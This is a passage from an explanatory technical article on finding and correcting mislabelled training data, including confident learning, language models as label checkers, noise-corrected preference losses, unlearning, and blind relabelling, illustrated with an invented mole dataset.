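| H | Malignant | 0.55 | None |
| I | Malignant | 0.15 | Benign |

The five moles labelled "benign" have an average benign probability of 0.72, and the four labelled "malignant" have an average malignant probability of 0.61. Mole E reaches the malignant threshold and mole I reaches the benign threshold, so both labels are suspect. Mole H reaches neither, but a simpler rule that always picked the more likely class would count it as malignant.

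The table of counts also shows which classes people confuse. In ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", which is too general but not false. They also proved that the method finds every wrong label and no others if the chance of an error depends only on the true class, the correct label is the most common one for each class, and the model's probabilities are not too far off.

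Real data often break these conditions. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, planted errors in images, text, tables and time series and compared four detectors. Confident learning came last overall. The best was SimiFeat, which compares an example's label with those of the most similar examples. The scores below combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Dataset | SimiFeat, symmetric noise | SimiFeat, instance-dependent | Confident learning, symmetric | Confident learning, instance-dependent |
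|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects) | 76.7 | 70.9 | 45.6 | 44.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 74.5 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Film reviews | 78.5 | 74.5 | 58.4 | 56.4 |
| Clothing photographs | 76.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 72.9 |

Instance-dependent errors, which are the most like human ones, were generally harder to find. Deleting the flagged examples usually made little difference to how well the trained models performed, and it could make them worse. When Goswami and colleagues applied confident learning to CIFAR-10 without planting any errors, the resulting classifier's score fell from 74.3 to 46.0, presumably because the method had thrown out many good examples.

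Confident learning beat seven competing methods in Northcutt and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10. Goswami and colleagues did not tune the detectors extensively, so the detectors' settings may explain part of the difference. A developer would still be wise to have people check a sample of the flagged labels before deleting the rest.

### Language models as detectors

A language model can check labels without training on the dataset at all. Nahum and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-4, four differently worded instructions each and averaged the resulting probabilities. The task was to decide whether a text agreed with its source. Two experts then judged every example on which the models disputed the label, without seeing either answer:

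| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts overturned | Share of disputes that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact checking (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

In three of the four datasets, when the models' predictions differed from the original label, the label was right more often. But when the models were more than 95 per cent confident, over two thirds of the labels that differed from their predictions were human errors. Those cases are useful for choosing which labels an expert should check next, but a developer who replaced all those labels automatically would still introduce a new error up to a third of the time.

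Removing or reversing the automatically flagged labels in the training data still improved fine-tuned models by up to 4 per cent. The detectors date from 2023 and 2024, and current models would probably raise fewer false alarms.

### Errors that detectors cannot see

All these methods look for disagreement between a model and a label, so they miss errors that the model has absorbed or shares for some other reason. Nahum and colleagues' error rates therefore leave out mistakes that the models shared. Goswami and colleagues point out that experts who see only flagged examples can measure a detector's precision but not its recall.

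The invented collection of 10,000 harmless moles shows how bad this can get. Doctors called 240 of the 400 moles with uneven borders malignant, and made the same mistake on 60 of the other 9,600. Suppose a model can tell only whether a border is uneven, and its probabilities match the labels it has seen. It gives every uneven mole a 60 per cent chance of being malignant and every other mole a chance of 0.6 per cent. The thresholds for confident learning then come out at 48 per cent for "malignant" and 98.4 per cent for "benign":

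| Moles | Number | Recorded label | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular border, labelled correctly | 9,540 | Benign | Accepted |
| Regular border, mislabelled | 60 | Malignant | Flagged |
| Uneven border, mislabelled | 240 | Malignant | Accepted |
| Uneven border, labelled correctly | 160 | Benign | Flagged |

The method finds all 60 scattered errors, misses all 240 systematic ones and flags the 160 correct labels that contradict the systematic errors. If the company replaced every flagged label with the class the method suggests, the number of errors would rise from 300 to 400. If the collection contained many real melanomas, the malignant threshold would be higher and the uneven moles might reach neither threshold. The method would then not flag the 160 correct labels, but it would still miss the 240 wrong ones.

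SimiFeat would probably fail here too, because the nearest neighbours of an uneven mole are other uneven moles, most of which are wrongly labelled. A second model helps only if it was trained on labels from different people or from biopsies.

Measuring what a detector misses requires checking some of the labels it accepted. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 labels and experts find that 300 of the 500 are wrong. The experts then check 200 of the other 9,500, chosen at random, and find 4 errors. That suggests the detector missed about 190 errors and found roughly 60 per cent of the total. With only 4 errors in the sample, the true number missed could plausibly be between about 50 and 480. It could be even higher if the experts share the labellers' misconception.

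### Correcting for random flips

A developer can also leave the errors where they are and change the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for human choices between two answers. Let L(w, l) be the usual loss for a comparison that answer w won and answer l lost, and let L(l, w) be the loss with the result the other way round. If a random share e of the results is reversed, the corrected loss is

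[(1 − e) × L(w, l) − e × L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why it works, suppose the rater really prefers A to B. The record names A as the winner with probability 1 − e and B with probability e. Averaging the corrected loss over these two possibilities gives

{(1 − e) × [(1 − e)L(A, B) − eL(B, A)] + e × [(1 − e)L(B, A) − eL(A, B)]} / (1 − 2e)

The two terms with L(B, A) cancel, leaving L(A, B) multiplied by [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e). Since (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, the result is L(A, B). On average, then, the model trains as if every record were correct.

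If a reward model gives A an 80 per cent chance of winning, the usual loss is 0.22 when the record names A and 1.61 when it names B. With an error rate of e = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07. If A is the right answer, the record names A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, so the corrected losses average 0.22, the same as the usual loss for the correct label.

The correction makes every record push the model harder, including the wrong ones. In ordinary training the strength of the push lies between 0 and 1. The correction adds e/(1 − 2e) to it, where e is the flip rate. That is 0.33 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 2 at a rate of 0.4. The wrong pushes cancel only over many examples, so the developer still needs the extra comparisons that random flips make necessary.

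Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 comparisons between film reviews, in which an automatic scorer defined the positive review as the better one. They reversed 40 per cent of the results. A text generator trained through an ordinary reward model wrote reviews with an average score of 0.78. The average was 0.94 with the corrected loss and 0.99 with no reversals. The same correction works for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

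The flips in this test were random and the researchers knew the rate. In practice a developer has to guess e by trying several values. The bigger problem is a bias that raters share. If A wins a share q of the recorded comparisons, training with the corrected loss aims for

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

which always lies further from one half than q does. That is the right direction if random flips have pulled the share towards one half. But in the earlier example, raters' liking for agreement lowered a truthful correction's share from 73 to 38 per cent. Correcting for a flip rate of 0.2 moves the estimate to 30 per cent. The formula treats the minority as partly a product of slips, so it strengthens the majority's mistake.

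### Error rates that vary between examples

Newer methods don't assume a single flip rate. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each comparison, the probability that the label was flipped. The estimate can use the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is to the model and how far apart the model scores them. Training alternates between improving this estimate and improving the chatbot. If the estimated probability exceeds one half, the method can train on the opposite of the recorded choice.

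They reversed comparisons in UltraFeedback according to features of the answers, trained the small model Pythia-1B, and measured how often it preferred the better answer in clean test data:

| Share reversed | DPO without correction | Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | Estimate for each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

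At 40 per cent, the fixed-rate correction did worse than no correction. The gain in the quality of the chatbot's writing was smaller. An AI judge preferred the new method's answers over the starting model's 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for uncorrected DPO.

The test favours the method, because Xu and colleagues used a formula of the same type as the estimator to choose which comparisons to reverse. They made the task somewhat harder by giving the estimator only the answers' lengths. Their proof that the estimate improves quickly also assumes that the model already predicts people's true preferences.

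If short answers lose unusually often, people may dislike short answers, or they may reject them only when tired and careless. The recorded choices look the same in both cases. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the position that noisy feedback alone is generally not enough to determine error rates that vary by example, so it adds a small set of labels known to be correct, equal to 5 per cent of the training data.

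Their method deals with answers that people rate one at a time as good or bad. A small network estimates two rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a good answer received a bad rating, and ν, the chance of the reverse. With r = 1 for a recorded "good" and 0 for "bad", the restored rating is

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

The network adjusts its estimates until the restored ratings match those of similar answers in the clean set. The reward model then trains with a corrected loss that uses both rates. The results below show R², the share of the variation in clean ratings that the reward model predicts. A model that always predicted the average would score 0.

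| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best method without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the improvement over a single rate does not require clean labels, though they add a smaller gain. The better scores carried over to behaviour. Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 on the safety test HarmBench when trained with the uncorrected PKU-SafeRLHF reward model, and 0.79 when trained with the one corrected by CleanRM.

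The errors were again artificial, and the "clean" labels were the datasets' original ratings, so any mistake the original raters shared counted as the truth in both the 5 per cent and the test. In a real project, the clean set has to come from people or measurements that do not share the bias. Otherwise the method will calibrate the rest of the data to the bias.

### Removing an error from a trained model

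The reliable way to undo the effects of a wrong label is to correct it and retrain the model from a point before the error affected it. This is expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is the attempt to adjust an existing model so that it behaves as if particular examples had never been in its training data.

Both approaches need a list of the wrong examples, which often includes more than the original labels. Suppose a model learned from a few mislabelled moles and then suggested "malignant" for 40 harmless ones, and reviewers let 38 of the suggestions stand. Deleting the original labels leaves those 38 wrong ones in the newer records, under other doctors' names. A model trained from scratch on those records would learn the mistake again. To find the 38 labels, the company would have to know which model had suggested each label, or search for similar moles and check them all.

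A partial list of the wrong labels can be enough if the remaining data contain plenty of correct ones. Of the 400 uneven moles, 240 have the wrong label and 160 the right one, so a model that learns the majority label changes its answer once the company deletes 81 of the wrong ones. Correcting 41 would have the same effect, because each correction removes a wrong label and adds a right one. But if all 400 labels were wrong, deleting 300 of them would still leave the model with 100 wrong labels and no right ones.

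Even a perfect unlearning method could only produce the model that the remaining data would have produced. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment with bad career advice, a random 5 per cent of the examples had the full effect, which suggests that a few wrong examples left in the data can be enough to preserve it. All of the fine-tuning data in that experiment was bad advice, so the outlook is presumably better when wrong examples are a small minority.

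A developer who cannot remove an error may still be able to limit its effects. Sun and colleagues found that training a model on a surprising text can make the text's keyword appear in unrelated answers. They developed two ways to reduce this effect, called priming, by between 50 and about 95 per cent.

The "stepping-stone" technique rewrites the text so that the words before the surprising word make it easier to predict. A rewritten version might describe a bright orange-red before it names vermilion. Sun and colleagues tried this on the 48 texts with the strongest priming, four for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75 per cent in PaLM-2 and by 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. Ordinary paraphrases and added explanations of the text's logical consequences reduced priming less.

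The other technique discards the largest changes that training makes to the parameters. Sun and colleagues found it by accident. They had expected that keeping only the largest 15 per cent of the changes would preserve what the model learned, and it did, but it also preserved the priming. When they instead discarded the largest 8 per cent and kept the rest, the median priming score in PaLM-2 fell by 96 per cent. The model still remembered the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama. Nobody has yet explained why the technique works.

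Neither technique removes the error, because Sun and colleagues designed both to let the model keep what it had learned. If the text is false, the model will still complete it with the false statement. Both also act on the training that introduces the text, so they are of little use to a developer who discovers the mistake months later and has kept no record of that training.

### Keeping the error from returning

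Labellers can help keep a known mistake out of new data by recording their own answer before they see the model's, so that the model's answer doesn't influence theirs. *WhoSaidIt*, a paper from the language-learning company Duolingo, describes how the company did this. Duolingo had about 195,000 short texts with inconsistent labels for facts about the speaker, such as age or diet, and could not afford to relabel them all. For each label, it chose between 2,362 and 3,000 texts. A language model disagreed with the old label on about two-thirds of them.

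One trained person per language relabelled these texts, and a senior expert audited a random selection along with some remaining disagreements. Including cases of agreement lets the auditors find errors that the model shares. The new labels for the speaker's gender matched the old ones almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian, but hardly better than chance in English and Chinese. Much of the mismatch came from clearer rules rather than corrected mistakes, and the selection favoured disputed texts. The study does not measure how much the independent judgements improved the labels.

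The labels were also not completely independent of AI, because Duolingo's experts wrote the new rules after GPT-4o had summarised patterns in the old labels. A bias in those summaries could have influenced every labeller through the instructions.

A company also needs to record how each label was made, including who gave it, whether they had already seen a model's suggestion, which model version made the suggestion, what it was and whether the person changed it. A developer can then leave model-assisted labels out of a sensitive training set, calculate how often reviewers let errors through, and find the labels and models derived from a faulty model. The record is reliable only if people are honest about how they label, and the contractors who secretly used chatbots were not.

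Finally, a developer can reserve part of each round's data for labels that people give without a model's help. Taori and Hashimoto's bound on amplification depends on this share. The developer should keep some of these labels out of training and use them to test the next model. They lose much of their value as a test if the developer trains on them or lets labellers see a model's answers to the same items.

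### The half-life of an error

Blind relabelling means giving examples to people who see neither the existing label nor the model's answer. If the developer chooses the examples at random, the sample includes errors that no detector would flag. The benefit is easiest to see as a half-life, the number of rounds after which half of a set of errors is left. If an error survives each round with probability s, then

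half-life = log(0.5) / log(s)

With s = 0.95, the half-life is about 13.5 rounds, and about 60 of 100 errors would remain after ten rounds. With s = 0.6, the half-life is about 1.4 rounds, and fewer than one of the 100 would remain after ten. This assumes that training neither adds nor removes errors, and that every error has the same chance of surviving in every round.

How much relabelling would it take to get from 0.95 to 0.6? Suppose assisted reviewers leave 95 per cent of errors in place, and the company has a share f of the examples relabelled blind each round. If people working blind repeat an error 10 per cent of the time, the survival rate is

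s = (1 − f) × 0.95 + f × 0.1

For a mistake like the one about uneven borders, which 60 per cent of doctors make without any prompting, 0.6 replaces 0.1:

| Share relabelled blind | Half-life if 10% repeat the error | Half-life if 60% repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.5 rounds | 13.5 rounds |
| 5% | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 41% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Rechecking the first 5 per cent of labels nearly halves the half-life of an ordinary error. Reducing the half-life to 1.4 rounds requires rechecking 41 per cent of labels for an ordinary error and all of them for the shared mistake. A small sample can achieve more than the table shows if it reveals a pattern, because the company can then recheck all the uneven moles at once.

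### Costs and objections

Lambert puts the price of a human preference at one to ten dollars, so relabelling a random 5 per cent of a million comparisons would cost $50,000 to $500,000 per round. If 3 per cent of the labels are wrong, only about one random check in 33 would find an error. By contrast, 28 to 62 per cent of the labels that Nahum and colleagues flagged using models were wrong. A company that wants to correct as many labels as possible should therefore spend most of its budget on flagged ones. It also needs random checks to learn which errors the detector misses, but a few hundred per round may be enough.

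Another objection is that help from a good model makes labels more accurate, as it did in the German study of pandemic tweets. Requiring unassisted labels for the whole dataset would lose that accuracy and, in a clinic, could harm patients. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's answer produces an unassisted label and still lets them use the model's help, though it takes some time. This works less well for doctors who have used the model long enough to pick up its tendencies, so some of the blind labels should come from people who have never worked with it.

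Relabelling can also erase legitimate disagreement. If a company replaces every label that a second person disputes, the majority's reading of an ambiguous remark gradually becomes the only one in the data. Keeping both labels avoids this and takes almost no extra work.

None of these measures corrects a mistake that nearly everyone makes. To check the labels on the uneven moles, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the doctors' judgement, but no doctor will cut out hundreds of harmless-looking moles to check a dataset. Following the patients over time is less invasive, and some of the benign labels in HAM10000 are based on it. But it is slow, and a company that retrains more often than the results come in must train on labels it cannot yet check.
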